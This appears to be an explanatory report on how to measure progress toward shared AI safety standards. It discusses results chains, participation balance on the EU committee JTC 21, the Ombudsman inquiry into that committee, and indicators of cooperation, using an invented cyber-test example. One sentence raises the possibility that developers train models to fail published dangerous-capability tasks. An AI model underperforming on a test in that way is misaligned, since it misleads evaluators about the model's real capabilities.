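# Measuring progress towards shared AI safety standards: process and output indicators

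## What is being measured, and why before the result is known

A shared AI safety standard is a definition, method or rule that several organisations agree to apply when they build, test or manage AI systems. Companies, governments, testing institutes and standards bodies can spend years writing one. In the meantime, funders, regulators and the public want to know whether the work is advancing, although it cannot yet have made any AI system safer. Evaluators cannot observe progress directly, so they rely on indicators, which are observable quantities or facts that serve as evidence of it. Process indicators describe how the organisations work together, and output indicators describe what that work has directly produced, such as an agreed test method.

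### Shared standards and the bodies that write them

The word "standard" covers quite different documents. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) follows a taxonomy that sorts them by purpose: terminology, management processes, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces between systems. In safety work, terminology standards define words, so that two laboratories reporting an "incident" mean the same sort of event. Test methods specify tasks, conditions and scoring, so that readers can compare results from different testers. A risk threshold is a level of measured capability or danger at which a developer has to act, for instance by withholding a release. Management requirements specify who in the organisation assesses the risks and who has the authority to stop a launch.

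Four kinds of body write such documents. Formal standards bodies, such as the international organisations ISO and IEC and their European counterparts CEN and CENELEC, develop standards through a set procedure among their members. Networks of government institutes bring together state-backed technical bodies, some of which test AI models themselves. Industry bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, let developers agree on practices. Regulators also run their own drafting processes, as the European Commission did for its code of practice on general-purpose AI. Another body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is still being planned.

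Most of these standards are voluntary unless lawmakers refer to them in regulation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers an industry-led, market-driven and voluntary approach, which it sets out in *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). An evaluator therefore cannot assume that anyone will use a published standard. Topics also differ in how ready they are for standards. In 2024, as Fort reports, NIST listed shared testing practices and incident response plans among those that were ready, and interpretability (techniques for explaining how a model reaches its output) among those that needed more science first. The lack of an agreed interpretability standard therefore did not show that committees were inactive.

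### Why evaluators do not wait for the harms to fall

The obvious test of a safety standard is whether it reduces harm, but accident figures can begin to change only after a committee has finished the text and developers have adopted it. Carr, Bloeschl and Loucks (2013), in *Evaluating stakeholder participation in water management*, describe the same delay in the joint management of water resources. Changes in the resource emerge slowly, and evaluation often comes before them, so an evaluator may record a failure when the programme has not had enough time. In the published successes they analysed, smaller gains such as trust, shared information and new organisations frequently came before the change in the resource. That is a reason to look for early signs of progress, though an abstract about water management cannot establish which early signs are reliable in AI.

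Harm also has many causes. The number of cyberattacks that use AI depends on the price of models, the skill of the attackers and the security of the software they attack. Attacks could therefore fall for reasons unrelated to the standard, or rise even though the standard prevented some of them.

The worst events are also rare, so a few years without one are only weak evidence that a standard works. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI-assisted attack on a power grid has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, and that a working standard would halve this to 1 percent. If the standard does nothing, the chance of five years without an attack is 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. If it works, the chance is 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent, which is only about 1.05 times as high. After five years without an attack, an observer who was initially 50 percent confident that the standard works would be about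 51 percent confident.

Waiting for the final result also delays the discovery of problems. INTRAC's *Outputs, Outcomes and Impact* (2023), a guide from a non-profit that supports civil society organisations, describes a project that hands out seed to farmers. Staff who check early whether the farmers have planted the seed can change course if they have not, but if staff measure only the farmers' living standards at the end, they discover the problem too late to fix it.

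NIST has begun to look for an earlier measure. Lane wrote *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (2025) for the institute, which then published Lane's *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (2026). According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, AI standards often lack clear metrics, and the proposed remedy is a theory of change, an explicit account of how an effort should lead to its result and what has to be true along the way. The article lists innovation, competition and public trust among the goals of AI standards, alongside reducing harm. A standard could do well on one goal and badly on another, so an evaluator has to name the goal before choosing the indicator.

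### The results chain

The results chain is the assumed sequence from inputs through process, outputs and outcomes to impact. Development agencies have used versions of it for decades, and the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) gives the usual definitions. The links below are adapted to AI standards.

Inputs are the resources used, such as money, staff, equipment and information. Process is the joint work, which the OECD lists under "activities". A process indicator measures who takes part in that work, how openly they do it, and how well they cooperate. Outputs are what the work directly produces, such as agreed plans, requirements, test methods and published standards, and an output indicator measures them. An outcome is a change in what organisations do because of an output, such as a developer adopting an agreed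 test. Impact is the final effect sought, here fewer or less severe harms from AI systems.

Each step in the chain rests on assumptions, and the participants have less control with each one. Panellists at a workshop on partnerships, summarised in the National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Sustainability Partnerships* (2009), illustrated this with a vaccine. Partners can develop the vaccine, which is the output. They have less control over whether it is widely used, which is the outcome, and even less over whether deaths fall.

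Agencies draw the line between outputs and outcomes in slightly different places. The OECD counts new knowledge or skills that result from the activities as outputs, while other agencies would call them outcomes. INTRAC's simpler rule defines outputs as the products and services largely within an organisation's control, impact as lasting or significant change in people's lives, and outcomes as everything in between. This rule suits standards work well because a committee controls the text of its standard but not whether companies follow it.

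In practice, evaluators concentrate on the early stages of the chain. The National Research Council workshop noted a tendency among partnerships to celebrate their own effort and to build their metrics around process. *Partnerships for sustainable development*, from the European policy research centre ECDPM, emphasises instead that most evaluations count short-term outputs and do little to explain how relations between the partners affected the results. The two accounts differ over which early measure gets too much attention, but on either account outcomes get too little.

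### An invented example: a test for dangerous cyber capability

In this hypothetical example, eight organisations want a common test of whether an AI model can carry out serious cyberattacks. They are four AI developers, two government testing institutes, a university laboratory and a security firm. The table shows their work along the chain, with made-up figures.

| Link | In the example | A possible indicator | What has to hold for the next link |
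|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Staff, computing time, a small secretariat | 600 working days promised | The staff know cyber security as well as AI |
| Process | Drafting meetings, written comments, trial runs | 7 of 8 organisations sent comments on the draft | Members settle their objections instead of shelving them |
| Outputs | A protocol with tasks, scoring rules and a threshold for action | All eight agree on 5 of 6 sections | Developers can afford the test and have time to run it before release |
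| Outcomes | Developers run the test and restrict models that cross the threshold | 3 of 4 developers tested their latest model | The test detects real capability, and attackers cannot simply turn to another model |
| Impact | Fewer or less severe cyberattacks that use AI | Number and cost of such attacks | |

The number of comments and the number of agreed sections are more informative when read together. Seven sets of comments and five agreed sections out of six suggest a group that argues and then settles. If only one section were agreed, the same number of comments would suggest a dispute, and the evaluator would want to know which section caused it. Five out of six overstates the group's progress if the missing section is the one on the threshold, because without a threshold no test result would require anyone to act.

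Even if the group does everything right, a ninth developer outside it may release a model that crosses the threshold, and the attackers may use that model instead. The OECD also counts unintended and negative effects as impact. For example, a published list of attack tasks might help an attacker, or tempt a developer to train its model to fail them.

The example also illustrates three terms that progress reports often confuse. The number of developers that have run the test is an indicator, and it has a value whether or not anyone has set a goal. A target is a chosen value of an indicator, usually with a date, such as all four developers having run the test by the end of 2027. A milestone is an event, specified in advance with a date, that counts as progress if it happens, such as the eight organisations adopting the protocol by 31 March 2027. Milestones are easy to check, but a yes-or-no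 result doesn't distinguish a group that misses the date by a week from one that has stopped meeting.

A group that sets a target also chooses how ambitious to make it. The Common Code for the Coffee Community, one of the partnerships at the National Research Council workshop, aimed to certify half the coffee market by 2015 and deliberately set this goal beyond its existing resources. We learn less about a group when it misses a target like that than when it misses one it had thought comfortable.

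### Hard cases: a signature, a draft and a pledge

Some common pieces of evidence can count as either process or output evidence, depending on the goal. If a ninth organisation signs the cyber group's membership agreement, the group has gained a participant but no text, so the signature is process evidence. It is rather weak evidence, because an organisation can sign and then stay silent. In a case described at the National Research Council workshop, the US Agency for International Development belonged to an alliance on sustainable forest products but never developed relations with its private-sector members, and dealt with the non-governmental organisations much as a donor deals with grantees. But if a foundation has paid a secretariat to set up the cyber group, the signed founding agreement is output evidence, because it is what the foundation paid for.

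A published draft is an output of the people who wrote it, but it is not yet evidence that anyone else agrees. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST released a first public draft of a method organisations can use to design their own AI evaluations, with comments open until 6 October. The draft is an output for NIST, and the number and range of the comments are process evidence. In its Zero Drafts project, NIST prepares preliminary standards, as thorough as it can make them, and submits them as proposals to private-sector standards bodies. A finished zero draft is therefore an output for NIST and an input for the committee that receives it. An evaluator who adds up "drafts produced" across both organisations may count one text twice.

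An outcome is a change in what an organisation does. A company that pledges to use a standard has announced such a change but has not yet run a test or held back a model, so for the cyber group the pledge is an early sign that an outcome may follow. For a campaign that aimed to win public commitments, the pledge is already an outcome, because a company outside the campaign's control has done something new. The company's policy staff who drafted the pledge can fairly list it as their output.

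INTRAC uses eye surgery to show that the same result can be an output for one project and an outcome for another. If a charity's own surgeons operate on patients, good operations are its output. If it trains a partner organisation's surgeons, the training is its output and good operations are an outcome. INTRAC advises staff not to worry much about the label as long as the chain from outputs to outcomes makes sense. That is sound advice within a single project, but the label matters more to a funder comparing a dozen AI standards projects, so the table of results should show whose goal each entry measures.

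### Evaluating to improve and evaluating to judge

The same indicators can serve both formative evaluation, which is meant to improve work that is still under way, and summative evaluation, which comes at the end of the work or of a phase and judges how far it produced the expected outcomes. *Evaluating Processes, Outputs, and Outcomes to Learn and Improve* (Ansell, Sørensen and Torfing, 2022) sets out a simple formative procedure. The group lists its planned activities with their deadlines and milestones, checks which it has met, and finds out why it missed the others. It then asks insiders and outsiders for feedback, discusses the lessons and redesigns the next activities. A summative evaluation of the cyber test would instead examine whether developers changed what they do, whether the protocol caused the change, and whether it would work elsewhere.

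Ansell and colleagues argue that both forms suit projects with clear goals, planned activities and a definite end, and that much collaborative work has none of these. For such work they add developmental evaluation, in which participants keep testing their assumptions and may revise the goal. Work on AI standards falls between the two. A committee usually has a defined document to write and a deadline, but the models change while it writes, and a cyber test that was hard when drafting began may be easy by publication. A group that drops an outdated task list and misses its milestone has probably done the right thing. A formative review would show this, but the group would get a lower score in a summative evaluation based only on the milestone.

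The purpose also affects who should evaluate. ECDPM recommends regular "health checks" during a partnership, for which an insider's knowledge is useful, and suggests that an external assessor may be better when the results go to the public. The advice also applies to the cyber group, whose members might well admit to a colleague that the meetings are going badly but leave it out of a report to their funder.

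### Baseline and counterfactual

An indicator shows progress only by comparison. The baseline is the state of affairs before the work began. The counterfactual is the state of affairs that would have existed without the work, and evaluators have to estimate it because nobody can observe it. In the case of the forest alliance, the National Research Council reports that the area of sustainably managed forest rose from 10.5 million to 26.5 million hectares over the period under review, an increase of 16 million hectares from the baseline. If the area would have reached 20 million hectares without the alliance (an invented figure), the alliance's effect is 6.5 million hectares.

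Before-and-after comparisons and comparisons with the counterfactual tend to differ more further along the results chain. *Impact and Impact Evaluation*, from the Evaluation Cooperation Group (ECG), which brings together the development banks' evaluation offices, explains that outside factors have more influence on higher-level outcomes, which makes the right counterfactual harder to determine. Close to the outputs, the counterfactual is similar to the situation before the project, so the two comparisons give nearly the same answer. In the cyber example, no common protocol existed before the group met, and probably none would exist without it. Adoption is less clear. Suppose one developer ran a comparable test at the start and three do now. If a second would have started anyway because a regulator was about to require it, the group can claim only one new adopter. Crediting the group with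 the protocol also needs some care, since several bodies are working on AI testing and another might have written a similar one.

The OECD mentions three ways to estimate a counterfactual: a control group that does not receive the intervention, a comparison group, or a hypothetical scenario. The cyber group has four developers and there are few others like them outside it, so only the hypothetical scenario is realistic. It is much more believable if the evaluator prepares it at the outset, because two years later developers who are proud of their protocol may remember their original plans differently. *Reality Check* (2025), a proposal for evaluating AI systems in real use, places this task at the start, when stakeholders and evaluators agree on goals, inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes and help to work out what might happen without the effort. For the cyber group, this could be a short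 record, made before the first meeting, of the tests each developer already runs and those it plans to introduce in any case.

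## Participation and balance of interests

The simplest process evidence about a standards project is a list of who takes part. In the invented cyber group, eight organisations joined and seven commented on the draft, and a progress report could present either figure as "participation". A funder could not tell from either figure whether the university laboratory changed anything in the protocol or whether the four developers wrote it among themselves.

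### Membership, attendance, contribution and influence

Membership is the formal right to take part. It can be counted from a membership list, but the count includes members who sign up and then don't take part. The word "member" also has two meanings in European standards work. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standardisation bodies, which vote on each standard, but "committee members" usually means the individual experts those bodies appoint. A progress report should state which it has counted.

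Counting attendance at meetings excludes members who joined and never came, but an observer who sits silently through ten meetings scores as high as the person who leads the drafting. Attendance figures also favour large organisations. A company can send three people to every session, while a small charity may have one person covering several committees. Someone who edits the text between meetings may hardly appear in the figures.

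Contribution is work on the text itself, such as commenting, drafting and editing. Raw counts give forty comments on punctuation more weight than one objection to a threshold. People outside the committee can also contribute. CEN and CENELEC put each finished draft to a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment through its national body. An evaluator who looks only at the committee's own papers may miss these comments.

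A participant influences a standard if its text would have been different without them, which is hard to measure directly. A practical approximation is to count the comments from each participant that the editors accepted. This works reasonably well for open disputes, but it misses members who shape the text without an accepted comment. The member who wrote the first draft may have no need to comment on it, and another may be so well known for opposing a strict threshold that nobody proposes one. Also, if five members ask for the same change, all five get credit, although any one of them might have been enough.

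### The effective number of interest categories

Counting participants does not show whether they want different things. For that, an evaluator sorts them into interest categories, which are classes of participant with a similar stake, such as developers, small firms, consumers, trade unions or academics. A committee with four categories sounds balanced, but one of the four may hold nearly all the seats. The effective number of interest categories corrects for this:

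N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Here p₁ is the share of the first category, p₂ the share of the second, and so on for all k categories. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

Suppose four categories hold 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent of the seats. The squared shares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.42, so N is 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4. The committee is as varied as one with 2.4 equally large categories, out of a possible 4. The sum is also the chance of drawing the same category twice if a seat is drawn at random, put back and a seat is drawn again, which here is 42 percent. With four equal categories, that chance is 25 percent and N is 4. If one category holds every seat, N is 1.

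An evaluator can apply the formula to any of the four measures. The next table applies it to the cyber group, again using made-up figures for the organisations that joined, their attendances over ten meetings, the comments they sent, and the changes the editors accepted.

| Measure | Developers | Government institutes | University laboratory | Security firm | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |
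| Attendance | 40 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Comments | 150 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Accepted changes | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 2.2 |

The group's membership is fairly varied, but the membership figure alone does not show who takes part or whose suggestions are accepted. Meetings are much less varied because the laboratory and the security firm rarely attend. Developers write three quarters of the comments, and the security firm has made none. The accepted changes are somewhat more balanced than the comments, since the editors accepted half of the laboratory's suggestions and only a fifth of the developers'.

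N depends on how the evaluator draws the categories. Splitting "developers" into large and small firms raises N even if no one new joins, so comparisons over time need a fixed list of categories. N also doesn't depend on which category is largest, so a committee with 60 percent consumer groups scores the same as one with 60 percent developers. Finally, N doesn't measure concentration within a category. If 60 of 100 experts come from developers, N is the same whether they work for 60 companies or three. If the concern is about a few large firms, the evaluator should recalculate N using employers in place of categories.

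A high N is not always the right goal. A committee on cyber testing needs people who have built and attacked such systems, and many of them work for developers. Because the score only describes the mix of participants, someone still has to argue for what that mix should be.

### Consultants and undisclosed clients

The formula assumes that each expert's category is known, which is often untrue of consultants. A consultant may attend on behalf of a client, or to learn the rules early and sell advice on them later. The earlier committee, with shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent, might consist of developers, consultants, academics and consumer groups, in that order. Its recorded N of 2.4 is calculated with consultants as a separate interest. The following table shows what happens when the evaluator finds out who pays the consultants and moves their seats to the clients' categories.

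| Who the consultants work for | Developers | Academics | Consumer groups | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 80% | 10% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Half developers, half consumer groups | 70% | 10% | 20% | 1.9 |
| Consumer groups | 60% | 10% | 30% | 2.2 |
| Half academics, half consumer groups | 60% | 20% | 20% | 2.3 |

All of these values are below 2.4. If the clients belong to categories already on the committee, the separate label makes the group look more varied than it is. The error is largest when the clients are developers, which is also the case that most worries critics of standards committees.

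Leaving the consultants out does not solve the problem. The remaining shares become 75, 12.5 and 12.5 percent and N becomes 1.7, which is too low if the consultants mostly represent consumers and too high if they all represent developers. An evaluator who cannot find out who the clients are should publish the range, here 1.5 to 2.3, instead of a single number. It is better to ask each consultant, when they are appointed, whom they represent on this committee. Consultants can list several clients or state that they have none.

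### Who sits on JTC 21

This problem is at the centre of a dispute over JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 to write AI standards. Its work includes harmonised standards (European standards requested by the European Commission) for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A committee of privately appointed experts therefore has considerable influence over what the law requires in practice.

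Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined participation in AI standard-setting in its January 2025 report, *Bias Baked In*. Later that year it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated standard-setting and that big technology firms in particular had too many seats. It also asked for a rule requiring consultants to declare their interests and disclose their clients.

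Outsiders cannot easily count the committee's experts by interest. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that the committee's internal platform lists the experts and the national body that appointed each one, but not their employers. An outsider has to reconstruct the list from public sources such as professional profiles and company announcements, which tends to turn up people whose employers advertise the work. Members who do not publicise their role are harder to find, and a consultant's profile rarely names the client. An outside count can still reveal a strong imbalance, but the evaluator should publish the number of experts found, the number thought to exist, and the rule used to classify doubtful cases.

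The Ombudsman asked how many members represented industry, consultancies, public authorities, civil society and universities. The Commission replied that it held no official statistics, but pointed to a questionnaire on nationality, gender and interests represented, which the committee's task group on inclusiveness had launched on 14 March 2025. According to the Commission, the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

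That answer is compatible with very different committees, even though it seems to contradict the complaint. The Commission gave neither a response rate nor separate figures for the four non-industry groups. Suppose that industry holds 48 percent of the seats and the other four groups share 52 percent. If they have 13 percent each, N is 3.4 out of a possible 5. If independents hold 40 percent and the other three groups have 4 percent each, N is 2.5. If all those independents work for industry clients, industry's real share is 88 percent and N falls to 1.3. These shares are invented, but each set is consistent with the Commission's summary. Settling the matter would require the number of independents and the names of their clients.

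The two sides also disagree about how much industry presence is too much. The Commission argued that translating legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are fair and justify a large industry share. They are a weaker response to the charge that a few firms dominate, because small developers and hospitals that use AI could supply expertise too. Counting seats doesn't settle who dominates either, since a minority of well-funded experts can write most of the text.

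### From seats to activity

The Commission's reply is more informative about individual organisations than about totals. EU law gives a special role to four bodies that receive EU money to represent weaker interests in standards work. They are often called Annex III organisations, after the annex that contains the criteria. All four follow JTC 21, so a membership indicator would give full marks. Their activity, as the Commission described it, differs a lot:

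| Organisation | Interest | Activity in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | Chairs Working Group 2, which handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all working groups and set up its own task force on AI and consumers |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and joins technical discussions in several working groups |
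| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environment | Appears to follow the work without taking an active part in technical discussions |

ECOS is a member and may attend meetings, but it contributes little. ANEC's experts are present everywhere, which they need to be to have influence across the standards, but their presence doesn't show that any text changed. SBS chairs an important group, which gives it some power over the agenda and pace, but a chair who openly favoured small firms would find it hard to get the others to agree.

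Funding is a poor substitute for these observations as an indicator of participation in JTC 21. On average, the EU pays ANEC €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, and SBS receives €1.65 million in grants for specific activities. Ranking organisations by these inputs would wrongly place ECOS above ETUC, which is far more active on AI despite receiving less than half as much. The grants cover standards work in every field, so ECOS may well spend its share on subjects closer to its mission.

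Commission officials are the clearest case of people influencing the standards without voting on or drafting them. Seven have registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors, though two of them are less active. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the AI Act and found problems with the level of detail, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission also assessed ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, and ruled that it could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system because it rests on a different idea of risk and serves a different overall purpose. The Commission can shape the text without writing any of it because it decides whether a standard will have legal effect. An evaluator who counted only votes or drafting credits would record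 its influence as zero.

Even active organisations face obstacles that the committee's membership at a given moment does not show. The Commission's evaluation of the European system, published in June 2025, identified long procedures, the cost of taking part, the governance of the standards bodies, and a shortage of skills. The Annex III organisations also felt that fragmented participation at national level weakened them at European level. This is plausible because the national bodies appoint the experts and cast the votes. A consumer group with a strong presence in Brussels but none in the national committees may argue well and still have few allies in the vote. Judging whether wider participation leads to better standards requires separate evidence about results.

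### What the standards bodies have to report

Regulation (EU) 1025/2012, the law on European standardisation, already requires reports on participation. Article 5 sets duties for the European standards bodies on the participation of stakeholders, including small firms, consumers and social and environmental groups. Article 6 deals with small firms' access to standards. Article 24 requires the standards bodies to send the Commission a detailed annual report on how they have carried out their duties, including those on participation.

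For AI, the Commission added a more frequent reporting duty. Its request requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, and each report must describe how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation of the relevant stakeholders". This covers two of the measures defined above, since "appropriate representation" concerns the mix of members and "effective participation" comes close to influence.

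The standards bodies, however, have to describe only their own effort, so they can meet such a duty by listing invitations sent, newsletters published and task groups formed. When the Ombudsman asked about transparency, CEN and CENELEC mentioned a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and stressed that this went beyond their usual practice. All of this may help people to join, but the number of subscribers doesn't show who drafts the standards. The union confederation ETUC had to remind readers of its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that current projects were confidential and refer them to their national standardisation bodies for details.

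This helps explain how the Commission could receive regular reports on participation and still hold no official figures on whom the experts represent. Requiring the standards bodies to publish counts would provide those figures. For each working group, they could state the number of experts in each interest category, the number who attended at least half of the meetings, and the number of comments sent and accepted. They could list experts with undisclosed clients separately.

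The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the current one, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, which Adach (2026) wrote for OpenForum Europe, a group that works on open technology. The proposal gives lawmakers a chance to define participation figures and require the same ones from every standards body.

### Counting by country

The platform records which national body appointed each JTC 21 expert, so nationality is the one characteristic that anyone with access can count without asking the experts. The same is true of much international work. Countries join ISO committees through their national bodies, as participating members, who are expected to vote, or as observers. Ranking countries by their participation in AI standardisation is therefore much easier than ranking interests.

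Such a ranking would have to draw on indicators like the number of committees a country has joined, the experts it has appointed and the chairs it holds. The first measures membership, and the second measures little more than that. Chairs can exert influence, though a country can hold many of them and rarely get its way. A large economy will also score well because it has more companies and experts, so an evaluator interested in effort would need to adjust for size. To assess influence, an evaluator would have to trace which countries' proposals were adopted in the final text.

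Country figures can also mislead about balance. Suppose that five national bodies each appoint ten experts to a committee. N by country is 5, the maximum, but if one multinational company employs all fifty experts, N by employer is 1. Real committees will be less extreme, but the example shows why a good spread of countries does not rule out corporate dominance.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 12 May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, while the request was still pending. The Commission replied on 28 August that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory did not use its right to ask the Commission to reconsider.

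The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission thirteen questions and requested to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She found it hard to reconcile recent court rulings with the Commission's earlier claim that it was not responsible for the process. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that the Commission must monitor work on harmonised standards in detail, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) that these standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

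In February 2026 the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process, but it resisted making the process more open. It argued that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal publishes a reference to it, so drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and the 2024 ruling does not cover them. It also argued that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The complainant had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission rejected these rules as unsuitable because such a requirement would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

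This last objection is a good reason not to copy the expert-group rules in full, but it does not count against disclosure, because a developer's employee can state who employs them and keep the seat. The commercial argument is stronger for draft text, which the standards bodies hope to sell once it is finished, than for a list of affiliations. Some secrecy may still be useful. The committee's code of conduct protects the identity and affiliation of speakers in certain circumstances, and people may compromise more readily if nobody can quote them. But a table of experts by interest category would not attribute any remark to anyone.

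In an April 2026 update on the inquiry, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitored the work and what it had done to make the process inclusive, but she considered transparency unresolved. She read the Court's ruling as taking no position on whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, and thought the Commission had treated that silence as a reason to withhold them. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness from the standards bodies.

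The Commission's argument about legal effect weakened while the inquiry was under way. On 14 October 2026, the Official Journal published the first reference to a harmonised standard under the AI Act, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems, which the Commission had assigned to Working Group 2. Corporate Europe Observatory had requested that group's minutes seventeen months earlier. Companies can now rely on the group's text for a presumption of conformity, but readers cannot look up which interests its drafters represented.

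Anjinho announced the outcome on 27 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent. The request concerns what the Commission should ensure the standards bodies do, and her April letter had asked whether the Commission had the legal means to ensure it. The Ombudsman cannot force an EU institution to comply, so the request does not by itself change what outsiders can see. A published count of JTC 21's experts by interest, with the consultants' clients included, would be evidence of change.

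## Quality of cooperation between the parties

Even a complete list of JTC 21's experts and their clients would not show whether those experts can work together. A committee that represents every relevant interest can still meet for years and agree on very little. Some members may lack the authority to commit their organisations, which may then reject what was tentatively agreed. Others may withhold information. In the invented cyber group, a developer whose model has just done alarmingly well at hacking may not want to share that result, although the other members need such results to write a good protocol. Members may also use the same words for different problems. If the government institutes worry about power grids and the security firm about stolen customer data, they can argue over individual tasks for months without noticing that they disagree about the purpose of the test.

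Evaluators look at five qualities: trust between the members, a shared understanding of the problem, candid exchange of information, commitment to the joint work, and the capacity to act together, which includes skills, staff and clear rules for making decisions.

### Ansell and Gash: a cycle of trust and small results

Ansell and Gash's *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008) reviews 137 cases in which public agencies and outside groups tried to reach decisions by consensus, and concludes that cooperation develops in a cycle. Members talk face to face, which gives them a chance to drop their stereotypes and find deals that benefit both sides. As trust grows, they become more willing to commit to the process. This commitment requires no altruism, only the belief that bargaining in good faith is the best way to get what they want. A property developer may negotiate with environmentalists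 simply because that is the surest way to get the houses built. Members then work out a shared understanding of what they can achieve and produce a "small win", such as a set of facts that both sides have established together. This gives them a reason to trust each other more, and the cycle continues. It can also run in reverse, when suspicion leads to weak commitment and dishonest communication, which confirm the suspicion.

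For the cyber group, a small win might be for all eight organisations to run one harmless task on the same public model and get the same score. The developers might then be more willing to share results from unreleased models. An evaluator can derive an indicator from each part of the cycle: whether members talk directly, share more sensitive information than a year ago, keep their promises to the group, describe the problem in the same way, and have finished a small joint task.

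The model also helps explain why a balanced committee may stall. Members who can reach their goals elsewhere, for instance through the courts or the legislature, have little reason to compromise. A developer that expects its own test to become the industry norm may attend the cyber group only to monitor it. Ansell and Gash note that organisations that trust each other deeply may still fail to cooperate because each finds it easier to act alone, while bitter opponents may succeed because they depend on each other. An evaluator should therefore ask each member what it would do if the group failed.

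This evidence is more useful for deciding what to ask than for predicting results. American cases and disputes over natural resources are overrepresented, and very few of the studies measured what the resulting policies achieved. Ansell and Gash gave up on analysing the cases statistically because the studies used inconsistent terms and left out too much data. Their definition also covers only forums that public bodies start, whereas companies and non-profits start many of the groups that write AI standards.

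### Emerson, Nabatchi and Balogh: engagement, motivation and capacity

In 2012 Emerson, Nabatchi and Balogh published a framework for a wider range of arrangements. According to The Intersector Project's *An Integrative Framework for Collaborative Governance*, these extend from cooperation between governments to regional projects with non-governmental groups. The table applies the framework's three central components to the cyber group.

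| Component | Elements | Possible indicator for the cyber group |
|---|---|---|
| Principled engagement | Discovery, definition, deliberation, determination | Share of objections that receive a reasoned answer |
| Shared motivation | Mutual trust, mutual understanding, internal legitimacy, shared commitment | Number of developers that share unfavourable test results |
| Capacity for joint action | Procedures and institutions, leadership, knowledge, resources | Share of assigned tasks that members finish on time |

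Principled engagement is how members work on the problem. HKU Centre for Civil Society and Governance's *Principled Engagement* calls this engagement "principled" because communication is open and informed and represents diverse opinions in a balanced way. Members go through its four elements repeatedly. In discovery, the cyber group would find out what its members care about and which tests they already run. In definition, it would agree on what counts as a serious attack. In deliberation, it would discuss where to set the threshold, and in determination, it would decide. A group that starts with the threshold may find that its members have different attacks in mind.

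Stout, Bartels and Love (2018), in *Clarifying Collaborative Dynamics in Governance Networks*, object that the framework describes many of the same factors as causes, parts and effects of cooperation. Leadership, for example, appears both among the conditions that start a group and as part of the group's capacity. They would treat knowledge and resources as inputs, and trust and mutual understanding as early results of working well together that make further cooperation easier.

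If a funder doubles the cyber group's budget, its capacity score rises and the group appears to cooperate better, although its members may behave as before. Recording money and staff as inputs is safer. The evaluator should also date each measurement of trust, so that readers can see whether trust grew before or after the members agreed on their first text.

### Surveys and indicator lists

The most direct way to measure these qualities is to ask the members. James Bell Associates' *Interagency Partnerships Compendium Measurement Instruments* (2018) lists two instruments for the depth of organisations' involvement with each other and eight for the quality of their interactions. The distinction is useful because organisations can share staff and a budget and still work together poorly.

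*Collaboration processes* (Thomson and Perry, 2006) divides collaboration into five dimensions: governance (how members make joint decisions), administration (roles and coordination), organisational autonomy (reconciling each member's own interests with the group's), mutuality (the benefit members get from each other) and norms (including trust and reciprocity). *Conceptualizing and Measuring Collaboration* (Thomson, Perry and Miller, 2007) developed scales for these dimensions using a questionnaire sent to 1,382 directors of organisations in a large national service programme. Factor analysis, used to check whether the answers grouped together as the theory predicted, showed a close fit. This is good evidence that the dimensions are a sensible way to organise the questions, but it doesn't show that groups with high scores achieve more. Directors may also see less friction than the staff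 who do the joint work.

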